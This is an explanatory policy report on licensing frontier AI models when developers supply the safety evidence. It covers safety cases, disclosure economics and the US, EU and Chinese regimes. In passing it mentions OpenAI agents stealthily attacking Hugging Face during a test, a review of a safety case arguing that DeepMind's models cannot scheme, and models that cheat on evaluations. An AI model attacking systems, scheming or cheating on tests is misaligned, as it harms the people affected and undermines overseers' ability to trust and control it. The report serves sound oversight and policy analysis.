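# Approving frontier AI models when developers supply the safety evidence

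## What does a licensor decide, and why does it depend on the developer's evidence?

Under approval regulation, a firm must keep a product off the market until a public authority accepts evidence that it is safe enough. Medicines and airliners are regulated this way. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some heads of AI companies have proposed the same for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In this report, the licensor is the body that decides, and the applicant is the developer that asks for permission. The licensor decides whether the applicant may deploy a model, to which customers, with which safeguards and for how long. The applicant holds most of the information the licensor needs for that decision, and earns money if the model is approved.

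### Approval, disclosure and liability

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether the methods of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suit frontier AI. They describe approval regulation as having two core powers. The regulator makes the firm run tests, and it can veto the firm's next step based on the results. Each power reinforces the other. A firm follows the regulator's testing rules because it cannot launch without the required results, and it tests more than it would have chosen to because the regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would. Most of the regime's cost comes from those tests, and little from the decision itself. A drug company also has a reason to keep the regulator's good opinion because it will have to return with its next drug, and a developer that releases one model after another is in much the same position.

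Disclosure duties require developers to give the government information without requiring its approval. The American Executive Order 14110 of 2023, for example, required developers of certain large models to report test results to the government, but it did not tie those reports to any approval. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats visibility for regulators and licensing as separate building blocks. Liability applies after harm has happened, when a court orders the developer to pay for it. Many industries combine disclosure, liability and approval, but only approval requires an official to act before the harm, and therefore to rely on a forecast.

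### What the applicant reports

In spring 2026 Anthropic held back the public release of its model Mythos, which, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026), could find security flaws in almost all websites. A developer's application to sell access to such a model would have to cover the model's capabilities, the risk they create, the effect of the safeguards, and the downsides of both the safeguards and a delay.

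Capability looks like the easiest of these for a licensor to measure itself. The licensor would need access to the model, people who know how to test it, and computing power. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) says that providers typically keep private the training data, the architecture, the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the training procedure. A licensor who can only put questions to the model has to infer everything else from a finite sample of answers. Even with full access, it would still need staff and computing power. According to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), the private sector holds nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight to industry. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, by Carpenter and Ezell's count, and there is no comparable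 workforce for AI. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House staffer in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, relayed reports that most staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, had spent much of the crisis over Mythos under a stop-work order.

Estimating a model's risk requires judging who will use it and what they will do with it, as well as scoring its capabilities. The developer has some evidence about likely use in its customer records and logs from trial users.

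Safeguards are even harder to check. Suppose the applicant reports that its filters block 99 percent of requests for help with an attack, and that employees review suspicious accounts. To verify the 99 percent figure, testers have to spend some time attacking the filters, preferably knowing how they work, and the result applies only to that version of the filters. The applicant, by contrast, built the filters, watched them fail in trials, and can rerun the test overnight.

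Tests can't produce the two cost figures. Filters use computing power and drive away customers whose legitimate requests they refuse. Delay loses the company contracts, and it also harms the public because security teams wait longer for a tool that would help them. The evidence for these costs is in the company's accounts and sales forecasts, and a company that hopes to escape a condition has a strong incentive to overestimate its cost.

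A licensor that repeated all the applicant's work could also use up a good part of the model's commercial life. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models on the pattern of aircraft certification, reports that an FDA review team has six to ten months for a new drug. It estimated that generations of AI models were one to two years apart.

All of this assumes that the licensor knows the model exists, which it may not if a company uses the model only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need facts about a system's training and capability to establish that the law covers it, but cannot compel the company to disclose those facts until they have established that.

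### One application in numbers

Private information is what the applicant knows and the licensor cannot observe. The applicant's type is the privately known characteristic that the right decision depends on. Suppose the cyber model is one of two types, low-risk or high-risk, with figures chosen only for illustration. Releasing a low-risk model carries a 0.25 percent chance of a cyber disaster that costs $20 billion, so the expected harm is $50 million. For a high-risk model, the chance is 10 percent and the expected harm is $2 billion. Release is worth $500 million to the developer and its customers together, including $400 million in profit for the developer. The public as a whole therefore gains $450 million from the release of a low-risk model and loses $1.5 billion from the release of a high-risk one.

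The licensor can make two mistakes. It can license a high-risk model, a false approval that costs $1.5 billion, or refuse a low-risk one, a false refusal that costs $450 million. If the licensor puts the probability that the model is high-risk at *q*, approval is worth 450(1 − *q*) − 1,500*q* in millions of dollars, which is positive as long as *q* is below about 23 percent. At 20 percent the licensor should approve, for an expected gain of $60 million. If it knew whether the model was high-risk, it would approve only the low-risk model, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 450, or $360 million. The developer's private information is therefore worth $300 million to the public. The licensor cannot get it just by asking, because a developer makes $400 million if approved and nothing if refused, whichever type of model it has, and so will always say the model is low-risk.

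False refusals attract less notice than false approvals because nobody can point to the people who would have benefited, so opponents of AI licensing emphasize them. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after Europeans could buy it, and took ten more years to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites expert estimates of thousands of deaths a year from this and related delays. It is advocacy, but refusals and delays can do real harm, and a licensor should weigh that harm when deciding.

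A rule is incentive-compatible if applicants do best by reporting truthfully or choosing the option meant for their type. Suppose a licence would earn a developer $400 million but requires it to pay for all the damage its model causes. A low-risk developer expects to pay $50 million and keep $350 million, so it applies. A high-risk developer expects to pay $2 billion, so it does not apply, and the licensor can tell the two types apart without testing anything.

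This can fail in two ways. First, applying must still be worthwhile for a safe applicant, a condition economists call the participation constraint. If the licensor adds tests and waiting time that cost the developer more than $350 million, the low-risk applicant stays away as well, and the public suffers a false refusal even though the licensor never reviewed an application. Second, a company cannot pay more in damages or fines than it owns, a limit known as limited liability. If this company can pay at most $3 billion, a high-risk applicant faces an expected bill of $300 million, which is less than its profit, so it applies. It would need to have at least $4 billion to lose before the threat of damages kept it away. Liability alone therefore protects poorly against the largest harms, because the damage can keep growing after the company's money has run out.

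So far the example has concerned hidden risk, which is settled before the developer applies. A licensor also faces hidden conduct. The developer may test half-heartedly, or switch off an expensive filter once it has its licence. *Certified Safe* also lists covert use inside the company and the deployment of a different model from the one the regulator approved. A rule that screens applicants well does little about any of this unless someone later observes what they do or what results from it. Some risks are hidden from the developer too. Anderljung and colleagues based their case for regulation partly on the fact that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and incentives cannot make an applicant disclose risks it does not know about.

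### Safety cases and the burden of proof

The format in which developers would most likely present all this is the safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough" in a given setting. It has four parts, which they illustrate with a sketch for a present-day chatbot:

- The objective fixes what counts as safe enough. In the sketch, the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people or more must stay below one in ten million.
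- The argument explains why the system meets the objective. The sketch uses an inability argument: the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, since it falls short of every capability that would be needed.
- The evidence consists of evaluation reports, expert consultation and the findings of outside testers.
- The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access, and how much improvement through better tools or further training the developer has allowed for before it must write a new case.

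British nuclear regulators adopted safety cases in 1965. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, the regulator must now approve an operator's safety case before the operator receives a licence.

The reader of a safety case starts by presuming that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the evidence counts against the applicant. In the example above, an unconvincing file costs the applicant $400 million. Usually the regulator has to prove non-compliance instead, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* points out that the regulator's ignorance then gives the provider room to evade. An applicant submitting a safety case still chooses the tests and writes the argument, though. Buhl and colleagues concede that review rests on judgement, so inadequate cases will sometimes pass, and that a regulator who never has to specify good practice may lose the expertise to recognise it. They also report that practitioners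 mostly consider safety cases effective, but that empirical evidence for this is thin.

The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* of "paper safety", in which a document merely rubber-stamps a decision. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering choices made throughout its development, and that tests on the finished engine are only one step in showing this. Developers of frontier models tend to argue from tests at the end of development. In one published template for a cyber inability case, Feakins and colleagues found that the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A licensor who accepts such a case has test scores but no reason to think they imply safety. The licensor can at least return the case and ask for that reason.

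The difficulty is greater for the cyber model because the applicant cannot argue that the model is incapable of causing harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) predicts that such arguments will fail for the most capable systems in general, and cites the stealth that OpenAI's agents showed in their attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to the paper, no known case shows that a model is harmless in every setting because its aims are sound. The applicant therefore has to argue from its safeguards, which are among the hardest things for a licensor to check.

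*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is somewhat encouraging for a licensor with few staff. It applies an established assurance method to Google DeepMind's published argument that its models are unable to scheme, that is, to pursue aims of their own by deceit. The review found important concerns despite little engagement with the developer. Outsiders can evidently find weak steps in an argument without repeating the experiments, but it is doubtful that they could spot a false or missing result in the same way.

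### Does drug-style approval fit frontier AI?

The comparison with drugs has become political. In May 2026, a senior White House adviser wanted new models "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). By July, another had ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Carpenter and Ezell had already examined the conditions that make approval work for medicines and found several that frontier AI does not meet.

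Drug approval relies partly on the molecule staying the same, but an AI model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product that needs a new licence. If little of the evidence about one version applies to the next, the licensor cannot pool evidence across versions the way the FDA pools the experience of thousands of patients. Companies that build on someone else's model also make choices that alter its risk, and they often know less about the model than its developer does.

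Deep uncertainty is the more serious objection. Pharmacologists know that a drug may damage the liver, and they have statistics on how often it does. With AI, experts may be able to list a harm without being able to estimate its probability, and there are other harms that nobody has thought of. Tests tend to cover scenarios that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell recall that American housing-finance regulators ran stress tests before 2008 but didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Nobody can now supply numbers like the 0.25 and 10 percent in the worked example with confidence. Critics of licensing made the same point in 2026. AEI, the Washington think tank, argued that a model's risks, unlike a drug's, are not bounded and measurable. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that nobody knew what would make models withheld at the government's request safe enough to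 release.

Unlike a drug that is shelved after failing its trials, an AI model that fails its tests can still be stolen and copied. The danger therefore begins before the developer applies for approval, and a country with lax rules exposes its neighbours to it. The licensor also can't count on seeing the developer's tests. Economic models of approval commonly assume that the regulator observes every experiment, which holds fairly well for registered drug trials but badly for work inside an AI company. Even drug companies can leave promised studies unfinished once they have approval. Five years after the FDA approved its new drugs of 2008, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to further study.

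Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible. The FDA began in 1906 with powers to remove drugs already on sale, gained the power in the 1930s to review drugs before sale, and could not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. They expect AI regulators to learn in a similar way, but admit that this is risky if the first disaster is hard to recover from.

*Certified Safe* replies that frontier development already has natural checkpoints. Like a new aircraft, a model is designed, built at great expense, tested as a prototype, then released and monitored. The proposal would require approval at the end of each phase. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would first need an authorisation. Its application would include the design, timetable, security measures and a forecast of the model's capabilities at set points during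 training. This partly addresses the worry about theft, because inspectors review security before there is anything to steal. Developers also have good reason to forecast accurately, since predicting too much capability means paying for unnecessary safeguards and predicting too little risks a pause in training. That incentive works only if the licensor can trust the scores recorded during training.

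The other part of the reply is that approval is designed for information gaps. A firm that wants a certificate has a reason to open its files and look for better ways to demonstrate safety, which a firm in an unregulated market lacks. Approval does create this incentive, but it also gives the firm a reason to produce evidence that persuades the licensor, whether or not that evidence is accurate. *Certified Safe* concedes that a firm might report its data fraudulently, and calls the challenges of demonstrating safety perhaps the most troubling of all. Approval gates determine when the licensor reviews a model, but not what evidence it needs to approve one. Until a standard exists, every request to release a model is refused, as Hyperdimensional wrote in June 2026, when American officials were restricting new models without stating any requirement a developer could meet.

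## Who approves frontier models today, and what evidence do they see?

As of December 2026, neither American nor European law requires an official to approve a frontier model before release. Chinese law requires a filing before a chatbot opens to the public, but the filing mostly concerns what the chatbot may output. American officials nevertheless kept two developers' models off the open market in June 2026, and several bills before Congress would turn that practice into law. These regimes differ in how much an official can find out without the developer's help, and in what happens to the model if the official does nothing.

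### The American executive order

The American arrangement is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave a group of departments and agencies sixty days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The same group had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joins can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early.

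The government's 30-day access period comes before the release to those partners, so it may end well before the public gets the model. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May would have allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* supports the cut because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

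Under the order, the developer supplies a model rather than an application. No clause requires it to hand over test results, a risk estimate or a safety case. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), however, expects participants to face probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming results, which come from testers attacking a system to find its faults. The order doesn't provide for a verdict either. After the 30 days, the developer may go ahead whether or not the government has finished, and section 3(c) states that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

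For the cyber model in the worked example, this would give the government good evidence of how well the model finds and exploits security flaws, because the NSA could use tests that the developer has not seen and could not train for. That advantage shrinks if officials share their assessments with developers, as the order allows. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who suspected another motive for the secrecy. He thought officials might be hiding that they could not agree on a better threshold than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. The government would still know little about the model's users and safeguards beyond what the developer chose to tell it.

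The Congressional Research Service lists other gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money, so agencies must pay for the work from existing budgets.

### Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and the two readings of American policy

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models Mythos and Claude Fable 5. Export controls normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, but these ended all public access to the models, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposes the administration's approach.

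Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. It had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, and at their request it began with a small group of partners whose names the government knew. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, after the preview had lasted twelve days, the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Officials did not publish the criteria for either decision, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence persuaded them to allow one company's model after suspending another's.

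One reading is that the United States has voluntary testing, plus an old national security power that officials used once in an emergency. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray takes the order's disclaimer at face value and reads section 3(c) as confirming that the administration is committed to working with industry instead of prescribing rules. OpenAI agreed to a request, though no statute required it to. Even the Center for American Progress grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

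On the other reading, this is licensing in practice. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* predicted as soon as the order came out that every developer with a relevant model would take part, because refusing would be unwise. The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together created a licensing regime, though no single one did, because the controls on Anthropic serve as a threat to every later applicant. In early August the administration reportedly completed the framework the order called for but declined to publish it.

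The second reading fits OpenAI's conduct better. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but it held back and waited for permission, as an applicant would. Two cases in four weeks are little evidence of a settled regime, though, and this one has only half of what approval regulation needs in Carpenter and Ezell's terms, because officials have a veto but no stated power to make a developer run particular tests. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't know which evidence would meet it. It may even prefer to show less, because any result it reports could become a reason for refusal, while no rule specifies what would count in its favour.

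Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over an attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. Nothing in the public record shows that the dispute influenced the export controls, but without published criteria a developer cannot rule it out. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

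### Bills that would make review mandatory

The American AI Security Act is similar to the executive order, but would make compliance mandatory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. It would have to do this before the first release and again after any substantial modification, which partly addresses the problem of models that change after approval. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

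The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. Deployment would then generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway. Gottheimer wants government testers because, he says, outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them. The government's own capacity is also doubtful, given the state of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the spring, and under this bill a staff shortage would lead to models being released without review.

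Three broader bills would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing.
- The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
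- The FRONTIER Act, in the version that Representative Lori Trahan has revised, also relies on independent verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

MONITOR has the most formal veto, but SAFE would give officials the best evidence. Under MONITOR, the regulator would decide on reports by outside organisations, and the reliability of those reports would depend heavily on who chose and paid the organisations. Under SAFE, officials could watch tests as the company ran them, including the failed ones that an applicant would be tempted to leave out. SAFE would also cover models used only in-house. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of SAFE, still puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she says that companies should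 be able to show they have done their homework before wide release. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong regulation, consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills. Their main complaint is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

The original FRONTIER bill, from July, focused on visibility. According to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, it required transparency reports and incident reports from anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, register, and undergo an independent audit every year. Such an audit can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but the company may release and retire several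 models between audits. A model would go on sale unless the regulator used the bill's emergency authority, acting on the developer's own reports or on an incident.

A separate Senate draft bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to a September Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

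Other proposals would have officials intervene much later or much earlier. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, which developers would have to report within 15 days. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. Representative Pramila Jayapal would instead require companies to obtain a public charter before they could operate. Under her framework, which is not yet a bill, high-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities, according to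 Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The government would then produce much of the decisive evidence itself, which would require computing power and staff that it does not now have.

### A standards body or a federal agency?

The heads of AI companies disagree about who should set the standards. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, favours an industry-funded standards body. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a similar body, a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton heads the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force implementing a voluntary accord with six companies. Those companies have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December,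 according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes giving the government the final decision. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises his outline for legislation, published on 30 November. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, the government could block it, and evaluators inside each company would have "employee-like access". Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

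An industry body would have more knowledge and computing power than a federal agency, but its members would be the applicants. They could lower the standard for every member by choosing which tests count, without anyone misreporting a result. A federal agency avoids that conflict of interest but depends more on what the companies tell it.

Developers draft legislation as well as supplying safety evidence. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. Amodei's November outline is more demanding, so Anthropic proposed two rather different standards for its own approval within about six weeks.

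### What the incoming Congress can pass

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More oversight hearings are certain to follow, but a licensing law is much less likely. Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and he can veto a bill. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). If every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to survive a veto.

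Wiblin thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might attract majorities of that size, but that strong general rules would probably have to be weakened first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) likewise expects Democrats to press for frontier safety legislation, but calls its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Democrats also haven't agreed on a new AI committee, because some incoming chairs want to protect their own jurisdictions. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that FRONTIER's Republican co-author had not signed on to Trahan's changes. So for at least part of 2027, American developers will probably still deal with officials who have an informal veto and unpublished criteria.

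### The European Union

EU law lets developers release a model without the regulator's prior approval, but requires them to give the regulator information about it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 describes how to meet these requirements. A developer that signs the code must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, by the time it places the model on the market. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

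The model report resembles a safety case. It describes the model and its expected uses, gives the results of evaluations, sets out the safeguards, and justifies the developer's conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also name conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office also receives at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request, which can be used to check whether a test measured what the developer claims. But the developer both supplies the evidence and defines the level of risk that counts as acceptable. The code normally requires outside evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

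Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission decides whether to use these powers, and it has no deadline for reviewing a report because the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. A low-risk cyber model would therefore reach customers without delay, but customers would also be using a high-risk one while officials were still reading the report.

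### China

China requires providers of some generative AI services to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, and covers services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider may do the assessment itself or pay a third party.

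The technical document TC260-003, of February 2024, first gave the assessment its numbers:

- The provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. In a random sample of at least 1,000, at least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable.
- It needed at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. In a sample of at least 300, the model had to refuse at least 95 percent.
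- It needed at least 500 questions that the model should answer. In a sample of at least 300, the model could refuse no more than 5 percent.
- Staff had to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96 percent acceptable.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced this document in November 2025 and keeps its system of question banks and pass rates. Chinese providers therefore know what they have to show, unlike American developers. The limit on needless refusals guards against models passing by refusing nearly everything.

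However, the provider writes the questions, draws the sample and can grade the answers. Officials can partly check these figures by questioning the model through test accounts before they accept the filing. But the 31 risks are mostly about content, such as political speech, discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. The cyber model could meet all four thresholds whether it was low-risk or high-risk, because none measures how much damage a capable user could do with it. The Interim Measures set no period after which silence counts as consent, so a provider that hears nothing has to wait.

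### How much of the evidence comes from the developer?

No law states what share of the evidence the developer supplies, so the estimates below are rough judgements based on who would run the tests and who would hold the results.

| Regime | Who decides | Developer's share of the evidence | What the authority tests itself | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Executive Order 14409 | NSA designates covered models; nobody approves them | Small on hacking ability, nearly all on safeguards and use | Hacking ability, for up to 30 days | Developer may release |
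| US: practice since June 2026 | White House and Commerce Department | Unknown | Unpublished | Developer waits, or releases and risks export controls |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | About half | Cyber and weapons capabilities, for 30 days plus 30 | Developer may release after the deadline |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary | Less than half | Models inside the company, before internal or external use | Developer may release if the model meets the standards |
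| MONITOR Act (bill) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | About half, with outside organisations supplying the rest | Little | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Most | Little | Developer may release |
| European Union | European Commission, after release | Nearly all | Nothing routinely; it may evaluate any covered model | Model stays on sale |
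| China | Cyberspace Administration | Nearly all | Answers to officials' own questions | Provider waits |

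## How does safety evidence go wrong when the applicant produces it?

A developer can mislead a licensor without saying anything false. It can choose an easy test, put little effort into finding out what the model can do, score doubtful results in its own favour, or omit some results. It can also sincerely believe that its model is safer than it is. Economists have argued since 1981 that a seller should gain nothing by leaving information out. Their argument shows what a licensor has to know before it can infer anything from a gap in the evidence.

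### When does silence give bad news away?

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. A sensible buyer wonders why he picked that chart. Milgrom and Sanford Grossman had each shown in 1981 that if buyers reason this way and a seller can prove any true claim, the seller ends up revealing everything he knows.

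Suppose each developer's model has a safety score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally common, and a developer can prove its model's score by opening its test logs. The licensor sets lighter conditions for models it thinks are safer. If every developer kept quiet, the licensor would assume the average score of 50, so developers with scores above 50 would open their logs. The licensor would then assume that the silent developers averaged 25, so those between 25 and 50 would open theirs too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to disclose it. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked for AI, a licensor could assume that any result missing from an application was the worst possible one, and would almost always be right.

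Unraveling requires the licensor to know that a score exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the earnings. In his model, a manager with bad news can pretend to have no news. Suppose that half of all developers never ran the safety test and cannot prove that they didn't. Developers with poor scores can then stay silent and pass as untested. The cut-off below which they do so is the score at which a developer does equally well by opening its logs or staying silent. It therefore equals the average score of everyone who stays silent, counting untested models at 50. If a share *p* of developers has a score, the cut-off is 100 × √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)). With half of them tested, every developer that scored below 41 stays silent. With 90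 percent tested, the cut-off only falls to 24, and about two-thirds of the silent developers are hiding a result.

In the worked example of the cyber model, a licensor should approve as long as the probability of a high-risk model is below about 23 percent. Suppose that one model in five is high-risk, that a test would reveal which ones are, and that one developer in ten has run it. Developers with a good result submit it. Of the remaining applicants, 22 percent have a high-risk model, so the licensor should approve them all, including those that already know their model is dangerous. Now suppose half the developers have run the test. A third of the applicants that submit no result then have a high-risk model, so the licensor should refuse them all, including the safe developers that never ran the test, who make up two-fifths of all applicants. In this second case, the public gains an average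 of $180 million per application. It would gain $210 million if the licensor could see who had run the test, and $360 million if the licensor knew every model's type.

Refusing applicants who report no results gives developers a reason to test, which is the main advantage of putting the burden of proof on them, as a safety case does. Applicants who report only some of their results are harder to deal with. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) discusses investors who do not know how long a fund has been trading, so its manager can drop the early months with low returns and present a shorter record. A developer could likewise start its reported results with the first version of its filters that passed. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test sometimes gives no clear answer. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, and the buyer cannot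 tell whether a missing result was bad or inconclusive. AI tests often give no clear answer because tasks are broken, the model scores near the maximum, or the model cheats. A licensor therefore cannot assume that a missing result was a bad one.

### Choosing the test and the effort

OpenAI's April 2025 report on its model o3 shows how much a test's format can matter. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent, so a reader of the report would have concluded that o3 was no better at this work than o1. The test's maker, SecureBio, recommends a harder version in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. *What do model reports say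 about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version had reached its ceiling.

This doesn't show that OpenAI chose the format to hide progress. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report came out, and OpenAI named the format it used. OpenAI also explained clearly how it modified another biology test. But an applicant with a commercial interest in a low score could make the same choice deliberately, and the licensor would see the same figures.

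Choosing what to compare a score with has a similar effect. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests of chemical and biological knowledge, which made the new model look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts faced a harder format on one test. The same results can be described as "slightly better than last year's model" or "at least as good as an expert", and a licensor would probably react differently to each description.

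The developer also decides whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for reporting both results. A low score with the safeguards on may only mean that they worked during the test, and it doesn't show how much harm would follow if someone bypassed them. Testing with them off measures the model's ability but not whether the safeguards work. The licensor would need both scores to estimate the chance of a disaster from the cyber model.

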